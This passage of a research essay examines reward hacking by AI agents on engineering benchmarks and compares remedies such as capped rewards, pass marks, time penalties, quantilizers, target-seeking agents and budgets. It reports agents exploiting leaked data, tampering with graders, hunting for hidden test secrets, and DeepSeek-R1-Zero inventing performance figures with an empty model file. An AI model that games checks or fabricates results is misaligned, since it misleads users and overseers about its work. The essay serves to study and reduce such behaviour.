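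The strength of this evidence for metric pushing depends on the task. Agents used the shortcut in 82.5 per cent of runs with shared sources and 72.5 per cent with near-copies, but in only 16.3 per cent of runs on the coin flips. The coin-flip files contained the correct answers for the visible test set, so agents could have copied them to get a higher score. The prompt forbade this, and in most runs the agents' accuracy stayed close to chance. Agents therefore did not use every available means to raise the score. They were much more willing to use a shortcut that resembled ordinary modelling than one that amounted to fitting random labels.

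Exploits were rare in the audit by Cole and colleagues. Language models read all 2,912 attempts, and the researchers checked every suspected case by hand. In 38 attempts (1.3 per cent), the agent's commands showed it trying to get a score without doing the engineering. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol searched unsuccessfully for the secret numbers used to generate the hidden test cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, 5.3 per cent. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because a separate copy of the checking code graded the work. Eight attempts that used other exploits earned some credit, which the researchers set to zero.

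| Benchmark | Highest possible score | What agents could see | Share of runs with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *INFERENCEBENCH* | None | A working copy of the scoring script | 6.1% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Zero error, or accuracy of 1 | The visible test set with its answers | 57.1% |
| Cole and colleagues | An estimated ceiling | Example cases, but not the hidden ones or the final grader | 1.3% |

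The rates are not directly comparable because Cole and colleagues counted only clearly deliberate acts, while Prasad and colleagues counted any final solution that relied on the planted shortcut. Still, the benchmark with the unlimited score did not have the most exploits. Access to a shortcut seems to matter more than an unlimited score. This fits METR's finding that o3 cheated far more often on RE-Bench, where it could read the scoring code, than on HCAST, though those two sets of tasks were not directly comparable either.

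Agents can also fit the cases they see without cheating. On 21 of Cole and colleagues' tasks, final submissions scored on average 18 points higher on the example cases than on the hidden ones. The researchers warn against reading this as overfitting, because some hidden cases are harder or different by design. On five of the nine tasks where both sets of cases came from the same source, the gap was at most about 3 points. When the researchers asked each model to forecast its own runs' hidden scores, the forecasts averaged 21 points too high. An agent that trusts the visible score this much will overestimate the value of its next improvement.

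### What the prompt and the scaffold explain

The prompt in Prasad and colleagues' basic set-up told agents only to optimize the visible score, so using a shortcut could count as following instructions. The researchers therefore ran half the tasks with an added rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data. The average rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, going from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 8.9 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 8.3. An unclear instruction can explain a good part of GPT-5.4's behaviour but little of the others'.

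Asking agents to think about validity did not reduce reward hacking either. In another version, agents had to label each experiment valid or invalid as they logged it and give a short reason. The reward hacking rate was 56.3 per cent with this requirement and 55.6 per cent without it. For six of the seven agents, a judge found signs that the agent already recognized the shortcut in at least 88 per cent of the runs that both original judges called reward hacking.

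Leaving things out of a prompt can change an agent's behaviour more than adding a warning. The usual prompt in *INFERENCEBENCH* lists legitimate ways to speed up a server. When the researchers cut this list to a single sentence about access to the machine and the internet, the judge flagged 6 of 12 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 2 of 12 by GPT-5.4. In many of these runs, the agent downloaded a version of the model that someone else had already compressed and served it under the original name. Twice, Opus also interfered with the evaluation files, but this did not affect the final scores because the researchers graded the servers with their own copy. The exact rates are uncertain with only twelve runs per model, but the score was still the same uncapped speedup, so the change in Opus's behaviour came from the prompt.

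Prasad and colleagues tested whether the scaffold affects reward hacking by moving two models from their makers' own software to a shared one, OpenCode. The rate of reward hacking rose from 50.9 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1 to 67.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither change is statistically significant. These scaffolds all let the agent read, write and run files in much the same way, so the result is weak evidence about scaffolds that restart an agent or hide the scoring code.

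The scaffold has a clearer effect on how long an agent works. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, only the scaffold guaranteed that runs lasted two hours, and without it the Opus run that stalled after half an hour would presumably have ended there. Prompts also affect pace, as the stated time limit did for Opus 5.5. But models differ even under identical conditions. With the same prompt and tools, Sol used nearly all its time and Opus did not. GPT-5.4 mostly obeyed the rule against shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate of taking them fell only from 78.9 to 73.3 per cent. Training is the most likely source of these differences, but that includes pretraining, preference training and the mix of reward types.

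### Two models with different training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of one part of training by comparing two models built on the same base model. The benchmark gives agents multi-step tasks, such as searching a large log file for certain records, with a 15-minute limit. The final answer either passes or fails. Each task has an honest solution and a natural shortcut, such as reading a file of grading data that the agent was not meant to use. Software searches the record of each run for six kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases.

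Thirteen models exploited shortcuts at rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining, but V3 then received mainly supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

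Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually uses problems whose answers software can mark right or wrong. If R1-Zero was rewarded mainly this way, a model can learn to exploit its tasks without ever training on an uncapped score. Comparing it with V3 doesn't establish this, because the two models were trained differently throughout the stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning may have made V3 less inclined to take shortcuts, in which case part of the gap would come from R1-Zero's lack of that fine-tuning. Thaman therefore describes the result as an association between reinforcement learning and exploits.

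The association also doesn't hold for every model that goes through heavy reinforcement learning, because later training can apparently suppress exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0 per cent. However, Thaman found that models with near-zero rates on the standard tasks exploited more on harder versions, where an honest solution takes more work. Removing the shortcuts from the environment cut the average rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent, without lowering the share of tasks that agents solved.

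R1-Zero's exploits look aimed at passing rather than at pushing a metric higher. In one task, it had to prepare data, train a model and report the model's performance. It read the program that checks submissions and noticed that the program never opened the trained model. It then invented plausible performance figures and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. An agent rewarded only for passing has no reason to continue once it expects to pass, so training with such rewards could make an agent more willing to cheat and quicker to stop.

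## Ways to limit a score reward

A pass mark removes the reward for scoring any higher, but it doesn't make an agent honest, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented its results to get past a checking program. Designers can also subtract reward for time taken, keep the agent's behavior close to what people would do, give it a target to hit, or limit the resources it can use. Some of these limits act during training and can change what the agent learns, while others only restrict a single attempt.

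### Caps and pass marks

With a score s and a limit c, a capped reward is

r = min(s, c)

and a pass mark gives

r = 1 if s ≥ c, otherwise 0

Neither rewards improvement above c. A cap has little effect if the agent seldom reaches it, as with the speedup limit in Dr. Kernel and the gold medal at the top of SandMLE's milestones.

A pass mark also leaves a weak agent with a reason to cheat. A commenter on *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If the bonus stops at a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can teach normally because they expect to pass anyway, but weak teachers still drill for the test to improve their odds. This fits Thaman's finding that models with near-zero exploit rates cheated more when honest solutions became harder.

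An agent can also keep working without limit to make sure it gets a capped reward. If the reward is 1 for reaching a pass mark and 0 otherwise, the expected reward equals the chance of passing, so raising that chance from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 0.009. The agent gains from even this small increase if the reward doesn't subtract anything for the work. Suppose a pass is worth $1,000 to the user, and each round of checking costs $15 and removes nine tenths of the remaining risk of failure. The round that raises the chance of passing from 99 to 99.9 per cent costs $15 but is worth only $9 to the user, and the agent still gains by doing it.

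| Rounds of checking | Chance of passing | Value of the last round | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | | |
| 1 | 99% | $90 | $75 |
| 2 | 99.9% | $9 | −$6 |
| 3 | 99.99% | $0.90 | −$14.10 |

An agent that maximizes its expected reward will run as many rounds as it can, even though the user wants one, because no number of rounds reaches 100 per cent.

Noise has a similar effect on engineering scores. If the grader's timings vary by 1 per cent (one standard deviation), a program exactly at the pass mark fails half the time. A program 2 per cent faster than required passes about 97.7 per cent of the time, and one 3 per cent faster passes about 99.9 per cent of the time. The agent therefore has an incentive to overshoot the mark, but only by a few per cent.

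How strongly training teaches this depends on how often rollouts fail. If each rollout passes 99 per cent of the time, about 47 per cent of groups of 64 contain at least one failure. GRPO gives a lone failure in such a group an advantage of about −7.9, which strongly discourages whatever that rollout did differently. At a pass rate of 99.9 per cent, only about 6 per cent of groups contain a failure, and the model learns nothing from the rest. I therefore expect training on a pass mark to encourage checking until failures become rare, and to have little effect after that. The objection is more serious for an agent that deliberately plans to maximize its chance of success than for one that has only picked up habits from its rollouts.

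The pass mark also determines which risks the agent takes. Suppose one plan yields 13 points for certain and another yields 10 or 20 with equal probability. With a pass mark of 12, the agent should take the safe plan, and with a mark of 14 it should gamble. *Utility-Probability Duality* shows that a person who delegates a choice can set a target such that an agent maximizing its chance of meeting the target picks the option the person would prefer. But the right target depends on the available options, so the person has to update it when the options change.

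MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that a satisficer, which accepts any plan that clears its threshold, might build a maximizer, since that would clear the threshold too. An engineering agent that needs a 2x speedup could similarly launch an automated search with no stopping condition.

### A price on time

For the user who paid $15 per experiment, subtracting 1.5 points per experiment was the one reward that ranked the rollouts correctly, but the designer had to know that price. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, estimate a price from the agent's own earnings. They replace the reward with a relative reward:

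r̃ = r − ρδ

Here r is the ordinary reward, δ is the time the agent's script takes to run, and ρ is the reward per second the agent could earn by using its time well. A slow script needs a higher r than a fast one to be the better choice.

The right ρ and the best available choice depend on each other. Dinkelbach's method, a standard technique for maximizing ratios, finds both by updating each in turn. The table shows this method applied to four options from one of Tian and Yang's simulations. The last four columns give the relative reward at different values of ρ.

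| Option | Reward | Time | Reward per unit of time | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.475 | ρ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Decoy | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Trap | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.525 | −0.60 |
| Fast | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.075 | −0.09 |

With ρ at 0, the agent chooses the trap, which earns 0.30 per unit of time. With ρ at 0.30, it chooses the decoy, which earns 0.475. With ρ at 0.475, it chooses the best option, and it still does at 0.50.

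A language model can write too many different scripts to list, so Tian and Yang estimate ρ from past scripts. At each training step, the software fits a statistical model to the recorded rewards and running times, giving less weight to older ones. It then draws 1,000 simulated batches of scripts from that model and divides each batch's total reward by its total time. It uses the 95th percentile of the results as ρ, to estimate the agent's reward rate when it makes its best choices.

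They prove that if each estimate is exact, the process reaches the best possible rate. If the estimates can be off by a factor of 1 + γ, ρ is between (1 − Rγ/(1 + γ)) and (1 + γ) times the best rate, where R is the longest possible running time divided by the shortest. On most of their contest tasks, the time charged for a script ranges from 0.1 to 600 seconds, so R is 6,000. With R that large, the lower limit falls below zero once γ reaches about 0.02 per cent, so the evidence that the method works in practice is experimental.

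### What the price changed

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 22 Kaggle contests from *MLE-bench*. The model wrote one script at a time, usually as an improvement on one of its earlier scripts. Given the same time budget, the model trained with the charge for time scored 19.2 per cent higher on average than a baseline trained the same way without it. This average excludes the contests with the largest and smallest improvements.

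In one contest, the task was to identify which of three authors wrote a passage of horror fiction. The baseline's script trained a large set of decision trees on two types of feature, took 13 seconds, and had an error of 0.727. The other model's script used word counts and logistic regression, a much simpler method, and had an error of 0.469 after 5 seconds. The time penalty did not reduce quality here, though Tian and Yang chose this example to illustrate their method.

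The prompt already included a request to save time by training on fewer rows or features, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a penalty to that request in a small model. A larger model might follow the request well enough to gain less from the penalty.

The second test was the NanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to reach a loss (error on held-out text) of 3.28 in the shortest time. At the end of the time budget, the model trained with RPG, Tian and Yang's method, was below 3.28 by a margin 85.7 per cent larger than the baseline's. If the baseline had reached 3.270, for example, the RPG model would have reached about 3.261. The researchers ran only two repetitions of ten training steps each.

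The NanoGPT baseline's reward also included a time penalty of one point per second. Every 0.001 of loss below 3.28 offset 20 seconds of that penalty, up to a limit of 0.03. The comparison is therefore between a fixed time penalty and an estimated one. The baseline capped the reward for lower loss but not for speed, so once the loss reached 3.25, the model could increase its reward only by finishing sooner.

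### Scripts that fail fast

Penalizing time created an incentive to crash. A failed script received r = 0, so its relative reward was −ρδ, which is highest when the script fails immediately. If ρ is 0.01 per second, an honest script that scores 0.9 after 200 seconds has a relative reward of −1.1, while a script that crashes after a tenth of a second gets −0.001. An immediate crash beats any honest script that earns less per second than ρ, and a high ρ puts many honest scripts in that group. Tian and Yang conclude that a script failing on its first line would beat every honest attempt, which is not strictly true. They fixed the problem by giving every failure a reward of −10 and applying the time penalty for the full time limit, so the crash in this example would get −16.

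A valid script that makes no real attempt at the task might still do well. In a contest where guessing scores 0.5, a script that submits the same prediction for every row could finish in a second and get 0.49 after the time penalty, far more than the careful script's −1.1. The model's average scores rose during the experiments, so it evidently did not just guess. A designer who uses a time penalty on other tasks would still need to check for guessing.

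The estimated price can also differ from the user's. In the earlier example, the first three experiments gained 8, 4 and 2 points, and the user wanted all three. An agent that maximizes points per experiment would stop after the first, because the average gain is 8 points for one experiment, 6 for two and about 4.7 for three. Stopping there makes sense if another task with an easy 8 points is always available. If this is the only task, the user misses out on $30 of net benefit.

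Tian and Yang's experiments don't show whether a time penalty teaches an agent when to stop. The software prompted the model for each attempt, so the model never decided whether to make another. The penalty could teach it to write faster scripts, but not to submit its work sooner.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can stray from ordinary behaviour to raise its score. Jessica Taylor proposed it at MIRI in 2015. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that skilled people would produce for a task. The agent ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth when q = 0.1.

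Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the central guarantee. If D(a) is the probability of plan a in the base distribution, a quantilizer chooses it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If a hidden cost is never negative, its expected value is therefore at most 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution. Suppose one plan in a thousand does $100,000 of damage that the score doesn't count, for an average of $100 per attempt. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most 1 per cent of the time, so its expected damage is at most $1,000. A maximizer will cause $100,000 of damage if a harmful plan has the highest score.

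Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee if the designer knows only the hidden cost's average under the base distribution and that the cost is never negative. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, another LessWrong post, calls this theorem the important part of the work, since training on human feedback already penalizes KL divergence from the original model. Quantilizers and KL penalties treat rare plans very differently. Raising a one-in-a-million plan to a probability of 10 per cent adds only about 1.06 units of KL divergence. A 0.1-quantilizer has a larger divergence, about 2.3, yet it can't raise that plan's probability above one in 100,000.

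Choosing q requires an estimate of k, the average hidden cost under the base distribution. The quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose the average score is 8 across all plans, 12 in the top half, 15 in the top tenth and 16 in the top hundredth.

| q | Average score | Guaranteed value if k = 0.1 | Guaranteed value if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.9 | 7 |
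| 0.5 | 12 | 11.8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 6 | −84 |

The best of these settings is 0.1 if k is 0.1, and 0.5 if k is 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how a designer would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. The guarantee also requires that the hidden part of the value is never positive, or at least has an upper limit. Carey shows that if this part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution has a guaranteed minimum.

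Quantilizers offer limited protection against overwork. If people waste an average of $2 per task on unnecessary experiments, a 0.1-quantilizer wastes at most $20 on average per task. But the people who ran the most experiments tend to have the highest scores, so the top tenth may be mostly people who overworked. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends results about power-seeking in maximizers to satisficers and quantilizers.

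The bound also weakens if the agent quantilizes each action instead of the whole attempt. With q = 0.5 at each step, a sequence of ten actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base distribution, and language-model agents often take hundreds of steps.

### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, Video Pinball, a Rainbow agent trained on the score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and kept scoring, much like the boat circling in the lagoon. Carey defined the true reward as the score minus a penalty for time in the trap, and trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring of 380 human games.

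On all three tasks, the quantilizers had a higher true reward than the agents trained to maximize the score. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation of all the human games on Video Pinball and on driving a car up a hill. They clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot task, and only with q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the score showed no clear trend as q changed. The guarantee didn't strictly cover the networks, because they only approximated the top share of the human games.

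The closest tests I know of on language models use best-of-n sampling. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so its probability is at most n times its original probability. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound, so best-of-n experiments are rough tests of quantilization. Gao and colleagues found that quality rises and then falls as n grows, and in 2026 Aouad and colleagues ran experiments that selected answers from a fixed model. Both sets of experiments suggest that the right amount of selection depends on how good the score is. They measured the quality of single answers, so they don't show when a quantilizing agent would stop working.

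In a discussion of risk-averse AI in Forethought's newsletter, one author calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers and satisficers would perform much worse, because they restrict planning everywhere and not just where the score is misleading. It concludes that neither is likely to be worth the lost performance. That loss would be severe for a discovery run like those in TTT-Discover, where the aim is to find something better than anyone has produced.

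### Aiming for a target

An agent that aims for a target, rather than the highest possible score, can finish its task. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that must keep the expected totals of one or more measures within a set of acceptable values. For example, it might be told to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. It gets no credit for buying more or paying less.

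With a single measure, the agent works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect after each possible action. Suppose the target is 14 points:

1. The agent picks any action it likes, perhaps one after which the most it can expect is 12 points.
2. Since 12 is too low, it also picks an action that errs in the other direction, after which it can expect 15.
3. It takes the first action with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because 12/3 + 2 × 15/3 = 14.
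4. It repeats this at the next step, with 12 or 15 as its new target for the remaining work.

The free choice in the first step can take other criteria into account, such as avoiding side effects or staying close to what a person would do. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these safety criteria too, and suggest choosing at random, with safer actions more likely.

The target applies only to the average, so an agent could average 14 points by scoring 16 seven times out of eight and 0 the eighth time. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce the variance, but a reliable agent is also likely to do more checking, which brings back the problem of agents spending extra effort to be more certain.

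A target also doesn't limit effort unless effort is one of the measures. The user who wanted three experiments could ask for at least 14 points for at most $45, which rules out a fourth experiment on average. As with a fixed cap, these numbers would be wrong if the price of an experiment changed. The agent also needs a complete model of its environment, with known probabilities, and no situation can recur. An agent that writes and runs code is far from meeting these conditions, though Dima and colleagues report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning could replace the exact calculation for a single measure.

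Learning agents can aim for targets without such a model. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents RS², a method that compares the agent's expected return with a chosen level and adjusts how widely the agent explores. The paper recommends RS² for tasks such as power control and inventory management, where the priority is keeping supply above a threshold.

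Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simulations come closest to testing a target with language models. But the target was part of the task, not of the models' training, so the runaway consumption in those simulations is weak evidence of how an agent trained to aim for a target would behave.

### Budgets and written stopping rules

A budget ends the attempt whatever the agent has learned, which limits waste. If a task can yield at most 16 points, each worth $10, a budget of $160 ensures that the user never spends more than the work could be worth. But an agent with a habit of continuing can still spend the whole budget.

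A written stopping rule can be more precise, but how well it works depends on the pattern of gains. The table shows the user's net benefit under five rules, again at $10 per point and $15 per experiment. In the first case, the gains shrink steadily. In the second case, experiment 2 lays the groundwork for experiment 3. After the gains shown, each gain is half the one before.

| Rule | Gains of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | Gains of 8, 1, 6, 0.5, 0.25 |
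|---|---|---|
| Stop after three experiments | $95 | $105 |
| Stop at 14 points | $95 | $105 |
| Stop after one gain below 1.5 points | $90 | $60 |
| Stop after two such gains in a row | $80 | $82.50 |
| Run 20 experiments | −$140 | −$140 |

The first two rules do best because I chose them knowing the gains. The rules based on recent gains can be applied without knowing them in advance. Waiting for a second small gain before stopping costs $10 in the first case but earns $22.50 in the second. A rule that stops only when the score fails to improve, like the one Askarbekuly and colleagues gave their coding agents, would never take effect here because every experiment improves the score.

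An agent can ignore a written rule, so the reliable limits are the ones that software enforces. Tian and Yang's sandbox killed contest scripts after 600 seconds (1,200 for four larger contests) and NanoGPT runs after 1,500 seconds. A hard limit can also destroy useful work, so they still gave credit to a NanoGPT run that had printed a valid loss before the sandbox killed it. Cole and colleagues saved every submitted version, which also protects an agent's work.

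Written instructions can also encourage an agent to keep optimising. Tian and Yang's NanoGPT prompt named the target of 3.28 and then told the model "do not stop optimising the model the moment the script crosses it". Stating a larger time budget can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 worked much longer on the aircraft task when its prompt allowed sixteen hours instead of eight.

Neither a budget nor a written rule changes the trained policy, so any habit of continuing will return if the next user sets a larger budget or forgets the rule. This hardly matters to a company that controls the scaffold and pays the bill, but it matters more for a model that many people run in their own scaffolds.

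Limiting the horizon during training changes what the agent learns. In myopic training, the update ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon, so the agent gets no credit for later gains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes 2025 experiments that combined this with an overseer's approval and avoided reward hacking that takes several steps, including in a task where a language model wrote tests and then the code to pass them. Myopic training also reduces performance. Suppose three successive experiments gain 8, 1 and 6 points, and the second makes the third possible. A horizon of one experiment would credit the second with only 1 point, and the agent would learn to skip that groundwork.
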